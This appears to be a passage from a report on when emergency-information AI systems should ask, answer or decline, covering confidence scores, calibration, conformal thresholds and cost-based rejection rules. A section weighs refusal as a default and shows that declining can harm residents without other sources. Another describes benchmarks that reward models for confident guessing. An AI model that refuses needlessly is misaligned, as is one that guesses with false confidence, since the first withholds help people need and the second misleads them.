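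The improvement is hard to interpret because the trained model was tested on a different set of 5,218 questions. Its input also included a list of missing facts, which an earlier step had prepared with access to the correct action. The list was empty for every question that the model should answer, so the input partly revealed the correct action. According to the abstract, training also reduced the rate of invented answers to 33.8%, but the results table gives that figure for one of the untrained systems.

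The trained model chose correctly for 78.4% of single questions but only 25.6% of questions within a conversation, probably in part because the 512-token limit often cut off the earlier messages. A system that asks a clarifying question creates a conversation, so it would have this problem as soon as the user replied.

Other models also have trouble using the reply. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a simulated user who answered clarifying questions, and added a detector to decide when the model should ask. The detector's success rate came within 0.08 of the rate for a detector given the correct labels, but across four models it did not reliably beat ordinary answering. Kamiński and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to how the models use the clarification. Results are better when the reply is ideal. In *AQuA* (2026), two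 small models correctly answered 80% and 73% of 100 highly ambiguous questions about images after GPT-5 supplied a single, precise hint. A resident's reply might be less precise, such as "near the river". An agency should therefore measure whether the final advice is right, as well as whether the system asked at the right time.

### A clarifying question or a branched answer

A system can give a branched answer instead of asking which meaning the user intended: "If you are in Zone B, leave by Station Road. If you are in Zone C, the bulletin gives no instruction." It can also state an assumption and answer on that basis, for example by naming Mill Road bridge when answering "Is the bridge open?" *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) counts stating an assumption separately from asking. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025), which trains models to pair each interpretation with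 its answer, notes that no single format is best for every user and application.

A clarifying question keeps the final answer short, but it takes time and needs a connection that lasts until the user has replied. A branched answer needs only one message, but it gets longer with each possible meaning, and a hurried user may follow the wrong branch or take "no instruction" to mean that it is safe to stay. He et al. chose the format by the number of options. If there are two or three, the reply answers each one. If there are four to eight, it lists them without answering, and if there are more, it asks an open question.

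Suppose a system first sends only a question, and the connection lasts long enough for 80% of users to reply and get their advice. The other 20% get no advice, so a branched answer would help more people if fewer than 20% misread it. The studies above do not provide a misreading rate, because most of them used programs in place of human readers. An agency could measure this rate by showing both formats to residents during a drill.

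A system should ask a clarifying question only if the possible replies lead to different advice and waiting is safe. If every reply leads to the same advice, it should give that advice immediately. If waiting is not safe, it should give the advice for each meaning, starting with the most urgent instruction. The advice for "Should we leave?" depends on the reply, but Zone B has already been told to leave, and the system cannot determine whether the user has time to wait. The reply suggested earlier avoids this risk by asking about Zone B and giving its instruction in the same message. For a question about tomorrow's shelter hours, a clarifying question alone would be fine.

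### Ambiguity and inconsistency

Systems sometimes give conflicting answers to two wordings of the same clear question. If a bulletin closes Station Road to all traffic, for example, the answers to "Is Station Road closed?" and "Can I drive on Station Road?" should agree. This inconsistency is a fault in the system, not the question. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) found that when people reworded questions, accuracy fell on most datasets and the answers became less similar to the original answers. The chatbot of Cal Fire, California's fire agency, has also given different answers depending on the wording.

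When a system's answers vary, the cause may be an unclear question or a fault in the system. To find out which, a tester can write out one reading in full, such as "At 14:20, does the county tell residents of Zone B to leave?", and reword it several times. If the answers now agree, the original question was probably ambiguous or underspecified, and it can help to ask the user for clarification or give a separate answer for each possible meaning. If they still differ, the developers need to fix the search step or the model, because the user has no missing fact to supply.

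## Whether a system can tell that its answer is likely to be wrong

A system can give a wrong answer even when the question is clear and the documents are current. For example, it might give a shelter's closing time when the user asked when it opens. To catch such errors, designers attach a confidence score to each answer, which is meant to be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. The system then shows only answers that score above a threshold. Most of the evidence on these scores comes from general-knowledge and health questions, and none of it comes from emergency documents.

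### Where the score comes from

A span reader already computes a probability for the span it selects. This probability is low when two spans score similarly, for example when a bulletin gives two closing times, but it can't show that every span is wrong.

A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer. This product shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of 3 tokens scores 0.73 and one of 12 tokens scores 0.28. Designers therefore often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 for both answers. Token probability falls when the model is uncertain about a fact, but also when it is uncertain whether to write "closed" or "shut", which mean the same.

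Agreement among repeated answers avoids the problem of wording. The system answers the same question several times with some randomness and groups the answers by meaning. In its simplest form, semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. If all ten answers mean "closed", H is 0. If eight mean "closed" and two "open", it is 0.50, and an even split gives 0.69. The measure detects guessing, but it misses an error that the model makes every time. Ten answers also take about ten times the computation of one.

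Designers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, even when the provider hides the token probabilities, but these numbers tend to cluster near the top of the scale. When Setiawan had models answer from memory, their average stated confidence was 91 out of 100. Moving the cutoff for trusting those answers anywhere between 0 and 80 changed no result by more than 0.3 percentage points.

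A model can express doubt in words instead. In *I Don't Know* (2026), RAG systems replied that they did not know in 234 of 240 runs with irrelevant documents. With incomplete documents, a plain GPT-based system still answered 19 of 30 questions confidently. Adding steps in which the system assessed its certainty cut these confident answers to 6, but also cut confident answers from 22 to 12 when the documents were relevant.

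Retrieval similarity, the score from the search step, helps only when the collection does not cover the subject at all.

The last source is a separate model that checks the finished answer. Some checkers are trained on past right and wrong answers and may miss new kinds of error. Others test whether the passage supports the answer, which should catch the confusion between opening and closing times.

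Having the same model check its own answers needs less computation. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) reports that when Qwen-7B answered only the 80% of questions it was most confident about in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, its error rate was 27.1% with self-checking and 36.9% with average token probability. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the error rate fell only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and summing the log-probabilities of the tokens lowered it further, to 37.5%. Self-checking probably helps less on TruthfulQA because a model that has learned a misconception repeats it when checking its answer.

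### Calibration and ranking

Confidence scores are well calibrated if they match the share of answers that are correct, so that about 80% of answers scored 0.8 are right. To measure this, researchers usually sort answers into ten bins by score and find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share correct. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin, is the expected calibration error.

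Ranking, a separate property, is how reliably a system gives correct answers higher confidence scores than wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The ten answers below are invented and sorted by score.

| Question | Score | Result | Share wrong from the top to this row |
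|---|---|---|---|
| Is Mill Road bridge open? | 0.97 | Correct | 0% |
| Where is the shelter? | 0.94 | Correct | 0% |
| Which road should Zone B take? | 0.91 | Correct | 0% |
| Is the sports hall open? | 0.88 | Wrong | 25% |
| When does the shelter close? | 0.85 | Correct | 20% |
| Where can I get sandbags? | 0.80 | Correct | 17% |
| Does the shelter take dogs? | 0.74 | Wrong | 29% |
| Are the buses running? | 0.66 | Correct | 25% |
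| Is the tap water safe? | 0.58 | Wrong | 33% |
| Does Zone C have to leave? | 0.45 | Wrong | 40% |

The average score is 0.78, but only 60% of the answers are correct, so the system is overconfident. Its scores still rank the answers fairly well. In 20 of the 24 possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer, the correct one has the higher score, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Subtracting 0.18 from every score would make the average match the accuracy without changing the ranking. A system that gave all ten answers a score of 0.60 would be perfectly calibrated here, but its scores would not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

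A system that uses its confidence score to decide when to abstain mainly needs the score to rank correct answers above wrong ones. Calibration matters more when the user sees the score, because answers marked "80% sure" should be correct about 80% of the time.

### Coverage and selective risk

If a system gives C correct and E wrong answers to N questions, then

coverage = (C + E) / N and selective risk = E / (C + E).

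Three thresholds applied to the ten answers give these results:

| Lowest score shown | Answers given | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 3 | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 6 | 1 | 60% | 17% |
| 0.50 | 9 | 3 | 90% | 33% |

A stricter threshold usually lowers the risk, but raising it from 0.85 to 0.88 removes a correct answer and increases the risk from 20% to 25%. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that selective risk is undefined if the system declines everything. The 0% in the first row is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that is wrong more than half the time could get three answers right by luck.

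Plotting selective risk against coverage for every threshold gives the risk–coverage curve. The area under it summarises all the thresholds in one number, and lower is better. For a short list, the area is the average of the last column in the table of answers, here 0.19. A perfect ranking of the same answers would give 0.11, and a random order would give 0.40 on average. The perfect ranking scores above zero because four of the ten answers are wrong and the system has to give them at full coverage. The area therefore depends on both the system's accuracy and how well it ranks its answers.

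### Unfamiliar questions

A threshold is reliable only if later questions resemble those used to choose it. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) is an early study of what happens when they differ. It used a BERT span reader trained only on SQuAD. Each test used 8,000 questions, half from SQuAD and half from one of five other datasets, which included news and trivia. The reader answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18–48% of those from the other datasets.

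Span probability was lower on the unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy. Answers with a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% elsewhere. A single probability threshold therefore let through too many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions.

Kamath and colleagues then trained a small checking model whose only inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the reader's five highest probabilities. Half of its training examples came from SQuAD and half from a third dataset that was not in the test. The table shows how many questions each method could answer if 80% of the answers had to be correct, averaged over 20 combinations of datasets.

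| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Span probability | 48.2% |
| Span probability, with the reader also trained on the third dataset | 51.8% |
| Checking model trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Checking model trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% |

Training the checking model on some unfamiliar material helped, even when that material differed from the test data, but most of the gap to a perfect ranking remained. The gains were larger when the third dataset resembled the test data. Without passage length as an input, the model's coverage fell from 56.1% to 51.7%, so it had partly learned to recognise unfamiliar material by its length, which might not help in a new disaster.

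The scores were also a poor way to identify unanswerable questions. On SQuAD 2.0, the checking model reached 54.0% exact match, while a system that declined every question would have scored 48.9%. An agency therefore needs a separate test for missing information, such as Joren and colleagues' sufficiency label.

An agency that monitors only how often a system refuses to answer can miss a failing threshold, because the error rate can rise while the refusal rate barely changes. In *Post-Abstention*, Varshney and Baral (2023) applied a threshold of 0.68 to a very small BERT model trained on SQuAD. The model answered 47.9% of SQuAD questions, and 15.4% of those answers were wrong. On HotpotQA, it answered 49.3% of questions, and 58.3% of those answers were wrong.

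### How retrieved passages distort confidence

Confidence scores become less reliable when the model receives documents. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) tested measures based on token probability and on agreement among ten sampled answers. One agreement measure roughly counts the distinct meanings among the answers, so a lower score indicates more consistent answers. For Mistral 7B on PopQA, a set of factual questions, this measure averaged 4.18 without documents and 1.08 with a document, whether the document was relevant or deliberately irrelevant.

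Soudani and colleagues set out five conditions that a good measure of uncertainty should meet. For example, uncertainty should rise if a document contradicts an answer that the model keeps, or if the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one. None of the measures reliably met these two conditions. When retrieved passages led Llama 2 to change a right answer to a wrong one, its measured uncertainty usually fell.

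They then adjusted the scores with a checking model that estimated how well the passages supported the answer. This raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA and from 0.67 to 0.76 on Natural Questions. Both language models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. The conditions also assume that the documents are true and do not contradict each other.

### Selective answering in 2026

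Some developers train a model to abstain instead of applying a threshold to its answers afterwards. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches at equal coverage, because a model that answers 5% of questions will almost always make fewer errors than one that answers 80%. The three models tested had 7 to 8 billion parameters and answered factual questions without documents.

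When the confidence score was plain token probability, 59.5% of the answers that the threshold withheld were wrong. With semantic entropy, 84.6% were wrong, about the same as the 84.3% for TruthRL, a leading method of training models to abstain. TruthRL still had lower selective risk because its training had also made the model answer more questions correctly.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only for accuracy and used a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to decide when the model should abstain. When both methods answered the same share of questions, the probe's error rate on those answers was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, although TruthRL did better in 10 of the 27 comparisons. The accuracy training often weakened the models' own confidence signals, especially in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe was less affected because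 the researchers refitted it after the training. An agency that updates its language model should also refit its confidence score and choose a new threshold.

A threshold outside the model is also easy to adjust. An agency could make its system stricter within minutes during an emergency, though the right threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. By contrast, training TruthRL with three different rewards for abstention changed its coverage by less than 5 percentage points in 8 of 9 settings. Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested their approach with retrieved documents, and results from Soudani and colleagues suggest that semantic entropy would do worse with them.

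### A threshold with a guarantee

Conformal methods choose a threshold that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose an agency wants no more than 5% of questions to receive a wrong answer. One simple version has four steps:

1. The agency sets aside 199 questions with known answers that nobody used to build or tune the system.
2. The system answers all of them, and staff mark the wrong answers.
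3. Staff sort the wrong answers by confidence score, from highest to lowest, and take the tenth score as the threshold.
4. In use, the system gives an answer only if its score is above the threshold.

If fewer than ten of the 199 answers are wrong, the system can answer every question. In general, for n held-out questions and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the k-th highest score among the wrong answers, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down.

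This works because, when one new question is added to the 199, the system can give it a wrong answer only if that answer is among the ten highest-scoring wrong answers of all 200. If the questions are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 200 is equally likely, the new question is no more likely than any other to have one of those ten answers. The chance that the system gives it a wrong answer is therefore at most 10 in 200, or 5%.

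The guarantee holds even when the confidence score predicts errors poorly, but the threshold is then high, and the system declines many questions that it could have answered correctly.

The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If it answers half of them, up to 10% of its answers could be wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead controls selective risk, the error rate among the answers given. Its method estimates this rate at each threshold, adds a margin for chance, and picks the most permissive threshold that still meets the target. The margin can be large. Even with a single threshold fixed in advance and no errors found, staff need to check 59 answers to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%.

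An average error rate can also hide a disaster in which the system fails badly. An error rate of 5% across 20 disasters of equal size could mean 1% in 19 of them and 81% in the other. Errors in an emergency are likely to cluster like this, because one outdated bulletin can lead the system to give hundreds of people the same wrong answer.

### Why a new disaster breaks the guarantee

Questions from last year's floods are not exchangeable with those from this year's earthquake. The place names, typical questions and bulletin format all change, and the share of outdated documents may change too. The threshold is still calculated from the flood questions, without checking whether answers about the earthquake are correct.

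Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, measured such a failure in business data from the COVID-19 pandemic. The method returned a set of possible answers that should have contained the correct one 90% of the time. For eight supply-chain tasks, Lee calibrated it on records from February to July 2020 and tested it on later ones. The sets contained the correct answer only 12–22% of the time in three tasks, 73–87% in four and 99.9% in one. Lee used more than 35,000 records to calibrate each task, so a shortage of data was not the cause. Standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their results were almost unrelated to how badly the method failed on each one.

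One option is to recalibrate during the event, adjusting the threshold as staff learn which answers were right. In Lee's three worst tasks, this raised the success rate by 48 to 72 percentage points, but in one of those tasks the sets of candidate answers grew to include 74–89% of the 459 possible answers. A question-answering system that did the equivalent would decline almost every question. Recalibration also needs fast and reliable feedback, and in a flood staff may not learn the correct answer until someone phones the shelter.

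Another method, which Lee traces to Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), is to give more weight to held-out questions that resemble the new ones. The agency has to know how much more common each kind of question has become. It also needs examples of every kind, because weighting can't make up for a set that has no earthquake questions. Finally, the same question and passage must still have the same correct answer, which is no longer true when officials close a shelter and the old bulletin remains in the collection.

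An agency could also leave a wider margin by setting its target error rate further below the highest rate it can accept. Barber and colleagues (2023) showed that the error rate can exceed the target by at most the distance between the old and new distributions of scores, on a scale from 0 to 1. If that distance is at most 0.04, a target of 1% keeps the error rate at or below 5%. If the distance could be 0.05 or more, this bound cannot guarantee an error rate of 5% or less for any target above zero. Nobody knows before a disaster how large the distance will be.

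A reasonable compromise would be to calibrate on several kinds of disaster, start with a strict threshold, and have staff check a random sample of answers from the first hours. Staff could estimate the current error rate directly from that sample, although the estimate too would go out of date as conditions changed.

### Confidence in a false document

None of these methods solves the problem of a system that correctly reads a false document. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave six open-weight models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. They measured each model's confidence as the probability it assigned to its chosen answer.

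| Pages supplied | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.665 | 0.151 |
| Correct page | 91.6% | 0.813 | 0.057 |
| False page | 42.5% | 0.477 | 0.456 |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% | 0.754 | 0.084 |
| Both, false page first | 71.4% | 0.654 | 0.168 |

When a model had only the false page, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Accuracy was 2.1 percentage points lower on the most confident quarter of answers than on all answers. When a model had both pages, their order could change its answer without lowering its confidence. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" when the correct page came first and "no" when the false page came first, with almost 100% confidence both times.

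Han and colleagues improved the results with a detector trained to recognise confident errors. When the models had only the false page and answered about a quarter of the questions, adding the detector raised accuracy by 33.4 points over confidence alone. But the detector was trained on labelled examples of the same situation, and a version trained to predict drops in the model's confidence did no better than chance. An agency would therefore need to collect false or outdated bulletins and label the errors they cause before a disaster began.

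The noon bulletin that still lists a closed shelter as open would cause the same problem. The model's ten answers to the same question would probably all agree, its stated confidence would probably be high, and a checking model would show that the bulletin supports the answer. These scores would have been the same before the shelter closed, when the answer was right.

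## When declining to answer is the better choice

Whether a system should show an answer depends on how likely the answer is to be right, how much harm a wrong answer would do, and what the user loses if the system declines. Even a reliable confidence score measures only the first of these. A 90% chance of being right may be enough for a question about where to get sandbags, but not for one about whether a tsunami warning is over.

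### Weighing the two costs

The standard rule for when to decline comes from early work on machines that read printed characters. *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (Chow, 1957) describes a system designed to minimise expected loss, using weights that the designer sets in advance for the consequences of each decision. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gives the best rule for when to reject a character instead of guessing.

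The same reasoning works for question answering. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, W the cost of a wrong answer and A the cost of declining. If a correct answer costs nothing, answering costs (1 − p)W on average. This is less than A when

p > 1 − A/W.

Suppose a resident asks which road is safe. A wrong answer does 20 units of harm, and declining does 1 because the resident can phone the emergency line. The system should then answer only if its chance of being right is above 95%. If the phone network fails, the resident has nobody else to ask, so declining might do 10 units of harm, and the threshold drops to 50%. With a 70% chance of being right, the system should therefore decline in the first case and answer in the second. These harm values are invented, and only their ratio affects the threshold.

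The rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the rejection cost vary from one input to the next, which would suit a system that checks whether the network is up. The system doesn't need an exact probability. If the threshold is 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision (*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, 2020).

The next table applies both sets of costs to the ten invented answers in the previous section, four of which were wrong.

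| Lowest score shown | Wrong answers | Questions declined | Total cost, phones working (A = 1) | Total cost, phones down (A = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline everything | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 90 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 70 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 4 | 24 | 60 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 61 | 70 |
| Answer everything | 4 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

Declining every question carries a far lower total penalty than answering every question when the phones are working, but the highest of any policy in the table when they are down. The thresholds from the formula, 0.95 and 0.50, do not quite minimise the penalty here because the scores do not match the true chances of being right. An agency can avoid this problem by adding up the penalties on its own marked answers at different thresholds and choosing the threshold with the lowest total.

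Chow also showed that the error rate can be calculated from how the refusal rate changes with the confidence threshold. Suppose that lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.90 means the system answers another 10% of questions. If the confidence scores are accurate, 5–10% of those extra answers should be wrong, or 0.5–1% of all questions. If staff find many more errors than that among the extra answers, the scores are too high.

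### When one error is worse than another

A false report that a tsunami warning has been cancelled is usually far more dangerous than a false report that it is still in force, but the basic rule treats all wrong answers as equally harmful.

Let q be the probability that a warning is still in force. Suppose a false "cancelled" does 100 units of harm, a false "in force" does 5, and declining to answer does 1. The expected harm is then 100q for answering "cancelled" and 5(1 − q) for answering "in force". The system should therefore answer "cancelled" only if q is below 1%, answer "in force" if q is above 80%, and decline in between.

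A single confidence threshold of 0.95 would lead to the wrong decision in both cases. The system would answer "cancelled" at 96% confidence, with an average penalty of 4. It would also decline to say that the warning was in force at 90% confidence, although the average penalty for that answer would be only 0.5.

If the phones are down and declining carries a penalty of 10, declining is never the best choice, because even wrongly answering "in force" carries a penalty of only 5. The system should then answer "cancelled" if q is below about 4.8%, and "in force" otherwise. This supports the stricter rule for cancellations suggested earlier.

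Errors in the estimated probabilities, as well as unequal costs, are a reason to use several thresholds. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold is no longer the best when there are such errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice, and describes a method that finds two thresholds by minimising the total cost.

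According to a company document reported by The Star, Google applies a stricter standard for showing information from trustworthy sources when a question could affect people's safety or finances. Users still reported errors in Google's search summaries during the July 2025 tsunami warning, so a stricter standard is not enough on its own.

Telling people that a warning is in force can also cause harm. News From The States reports that the same warning brought major roads on Oʻahu to a standstill and that drivers feared they would not get out in time. Honolulu's emergency department later concluded that the public had needed clearer evacuation instructions. A false answer of "in force" could put people on those roads unnecessarily, so a system should not treat that error as harmless.

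Real warnings also have more than two states. The Hawaii Tourism Authority's *Tsunami Update #2* (2025) reports that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center downgraded Hawaii's warning to an advisory at 10:38 pm. The Kauai Emergency Management Agency's *9:00 A.M., July 30, County of Kaua‘i, Tsunami Advisory cancelled* (2025) records that the county gave the all clear for its evacuation zones at 11:15 pm and that the centre cancelled the advisory there at 9:00 the next morning. At 11 pm, "The warning is over" would have been true, but a family might have taken it as permission to go home before the all clear. The agency therefore has to rate how harmful each answer would be in each actual situation, including answers that are true but easy to misunderstand.

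### Is refusing the safe default?

The case for refusing whenever the system is in doubt rests on three premises:

1. A wrong answer does more harm than no answer.
2. The system can tell when it is likely to be wrong.
3. The person has a better source to turn to.

In the cost rule, the first premise means that W is larger than A, the second that the system can estimate p, and the third that A is small.

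Declining is the better choice when a wrong answer would do more harm than no answer. This is clearly so for a false cancellation, which gives people a reason to stop looking, whereas people who get no answer may keep looking. It is less clear for sandbags, because a wrong address wastes a drive but a refusal may leave the house unprotected. In first aid, declining can do more harm. If someone is bleeding heavily and no ambulance can come, roughly correct advice may be much better than none, and a reply that only advises calling emergency services loses marks under one first-aid rubric.

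The general objection to declining is that people in danger have to act whether or not the system answers. A driver at a fork will take one of the two roads, and without an answer may choose the flooded one. One reply is that the driver can still look at the road and read the signs, and will probably drive more carefully without false reassurance. This is persuasive if the driver can see the water, but not if the flooded stretch is 10 km away. The assumption that people can judge the danger themselves therefore has to be checked for each type of question.

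**Declining to answer is the better choice when the system can tell that it is likely to be wrong.** The evidence that systems can do this is mixed at best, and it comes from general questions. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for those that didn't. Overall, expressions of doubt distinguished wrong answers from right ones only slightly better than chance (an AUROC of 0.56). When a question didn't specify what it referred to, 52.0% of the answers were wrong, but only 5.7% of the answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption.

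Numerical confidence scores also miss many errors. *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) used models' own confidence to train them to abstain. The models still answered 39% of all questions wrongly, and in most of these cases their confidence was too high for the error to be detected. *CalibraRL* (2026), a study of RAG, also found many wrong answers with confidence above 0.8.

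A confidence score that doesn't distinguish a system's right answers from its wrong ones can strengthen the case for declining. Suppose a system with such a score is right about shelter hours 80% of the time. If the penalty is 20 for a wrong answer (W) and 1 for declining (A), answering has an average penalty of 4, so the system should decline every question about shelter hours. It can't decline only the ones it would get wrong, but an agency can still have it decline by subject and send these questions to a register that staff keep up to date.

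Declining to answer is the better choice when the person can reach a better source. On an ordinary day, a resident can call the county. In a disaster, the lines may be down or busy, the resident may not speak the call-taker's language, and the call-taker may know no more than the system. After the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake, for example, local governments were in disarray at first.

Refusals can also send staff more questions than they can answer. Suppose residents ask 10,000 questions in an hour, the system declines 4,000 and refers them to a phone line, and staff can answer 500 calls. If a refusal carries a penalty of 1 for people who get through and 10 for those who don't, the average penalty is about 8.9, and the threshold for answering should be near 0.56 instead of 0.95. One remedy is to minimise the penalty while keeping the refusal rate below a set limit, an approach that *Abstaining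 Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* attributes to Pietraszek. The agency could base that limit on the number of staff on duty.

The best reply to this objection is that an agency can prepare better sources in advance, such as bulletins stored on the phone, printed maps and extra call-takers, which make a refusal less harmful. This justifies refusing only where the agency has made those preparations. Refusing is a reasonable default for questions about cancelled warnings while the phone line is working, but a poor one for questions about first aid when nobody can be reached.

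### Tests that reward guessing

Many language models guess even when they have the option to decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that standard tests encourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than declining. OpenAI's summary of the argument, *Why language models hallucinate*, gives the example of guessing a stranger's birthday, which has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

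Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so a model that guesses looks better than an equally capable one that answers "I don't know" when uncertain. Adding search does not remove the problem, because these benchmarks still reward guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

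They propose that each test question state a confidence target t and the penalty for missing it. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is above t. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The 2025 paper gives 2 for a target of 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

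This is Chow's rule expressed as a test score. Setting t = 1 − A/W makes the penalty W/A − 1, so the road question would carry a penalty of 19 when the phones work and 1 when they are down. An agency could use these two penalties to score the same system in both situations.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple way to reduce errors on 4,326 factual questions. Each of four models answered twice, compared its two answers, and declined if they disagreed.

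| Model | Accuracy, without / with the comparison | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without / with the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.46 / 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 / 0.42 | 0.18 / 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 / 0.36 | 0.22 / 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 / 0.34 | 0.14 / 0.17 |

The comparison lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it, but it raised every model's score when errors carried a penalty. Stating the penalty in the question also helped on its own, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18. Without the comparison, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at judging their chances of answering correctly.

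One objection to the proposal is that real users rarely state a confidence target, which Kalai and colleagues accept. A resident asking about a flooded road will not add "answer only if you are 95% sure", but the agency can add the instruction for them. *I-CALM* (2026) studies this approach by stating the payoffs in the prompt, without retraining the model.

They also concede that penalties matched to real harm would be impractical for general tests, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. This matters less to a single agency, which knows its application and many of its users. A harder problem is that the scoring covers only correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, with no category for a partial answer that identifies what information is missing. It also sets one penalty per question, so a false "cancelled" cannot lose more points than a false "in force".

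Models may also ignore the stated target. Wu and colleagues had earlier trained a model with many different targets, but it made about the same share of errors whatever the target was. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a step in the training method. The method compares several answers to the same question by subtracting their average reward from each answer's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If half the answers are right and earn 1, and half are wrong and earn −9, the rewards become 1 and −1. The result is the same if wrong answers earn −1, so the size of the penalty is lost.

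After removing the division and limiting the largest penalties, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model that did respond to the accuracy target. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's refusals rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, short of the highest target. On average, its accuracy fell 1 percentage point short of the target on HotpotQA, which was part of its training, but 38 points short on SimpleQA-Verified, a test of factual recall. An agency that sets a target should therefore measure whether the model meets it.

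Better scoring may not change commercial products much. Wei Xing, a university lecturer writing in ScienceAlert, argues that users want confident answers to any question, and that guessing quickly takes less computation than judging uncertainty carefully. Public agencies have less reason to give users the confidence they want, but the amount of computation still matters to them, especially if the system has to run on a phone.

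### What should follow a refusal

A refusal does less harm if the system then does something useful, such as trying another method, passing the question to a person, or showing the last official instruction with the time it was issued.

Varshney and Baral used the small BERT model described earlier to study second attempts at questions the system had declined. One method reworded the question ten times and combined the answers. Another used a checking model to re-examine the ten best candidate answers. With a threshold of 0.5, the system initially declined 3,411 SQuAD questions. It then answered 1,110 of them using the checking model and 277 using rewording, including 127 that it answered with both methods.

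Many of the answers recovered by re-examination were wrong. With a threshold of 0.68, re-examination raised coverage on SQuAD by about 5 percentage points, to 52.7%, and the error rate among all given answers by 1 point, to 16.4%. This implies that about 27% of the recovered answers were wrong, which is within the 50% limit for when the phone network has failed but far above the 5% limit for when it works. On HotpotQA, which the model had not trained on, about 59% of the recovered answers were wrong, which is above both limits.

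Each extra attempt is another chance for a wrong answer to pass the threshold. If one attempt lets a wrong answer through 5% of the time, three independent attempts let at least one through about 14% of the time. A second attempt is more promising when it uses new information, such as a shelter register or the latest bulletins, than when it rereads the same passages.

Varshney and Baral also tried showing a person the two best candidates for each declined question. On SQuAD, with a threshold of 0.8, this reduced the error rate from 34.2% to 26.3% while every question got a response. The calculation assumes that the person always picks the correct candidate when it is one of the two. A call-taker might be able to do this by phoning the shelter, but a resident who sees "open" and "closed" side by side has no way to tell which is correct.

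When the system refers a question to staff, it should send them the user's location, the passages it found and the reason it declined, so that the user does not have to start again. It should also tell the user how long a reply is likely to take. Staff can then add the confirmed answer to the collection with a timestamp, so that the next person who asks will not need a referral.

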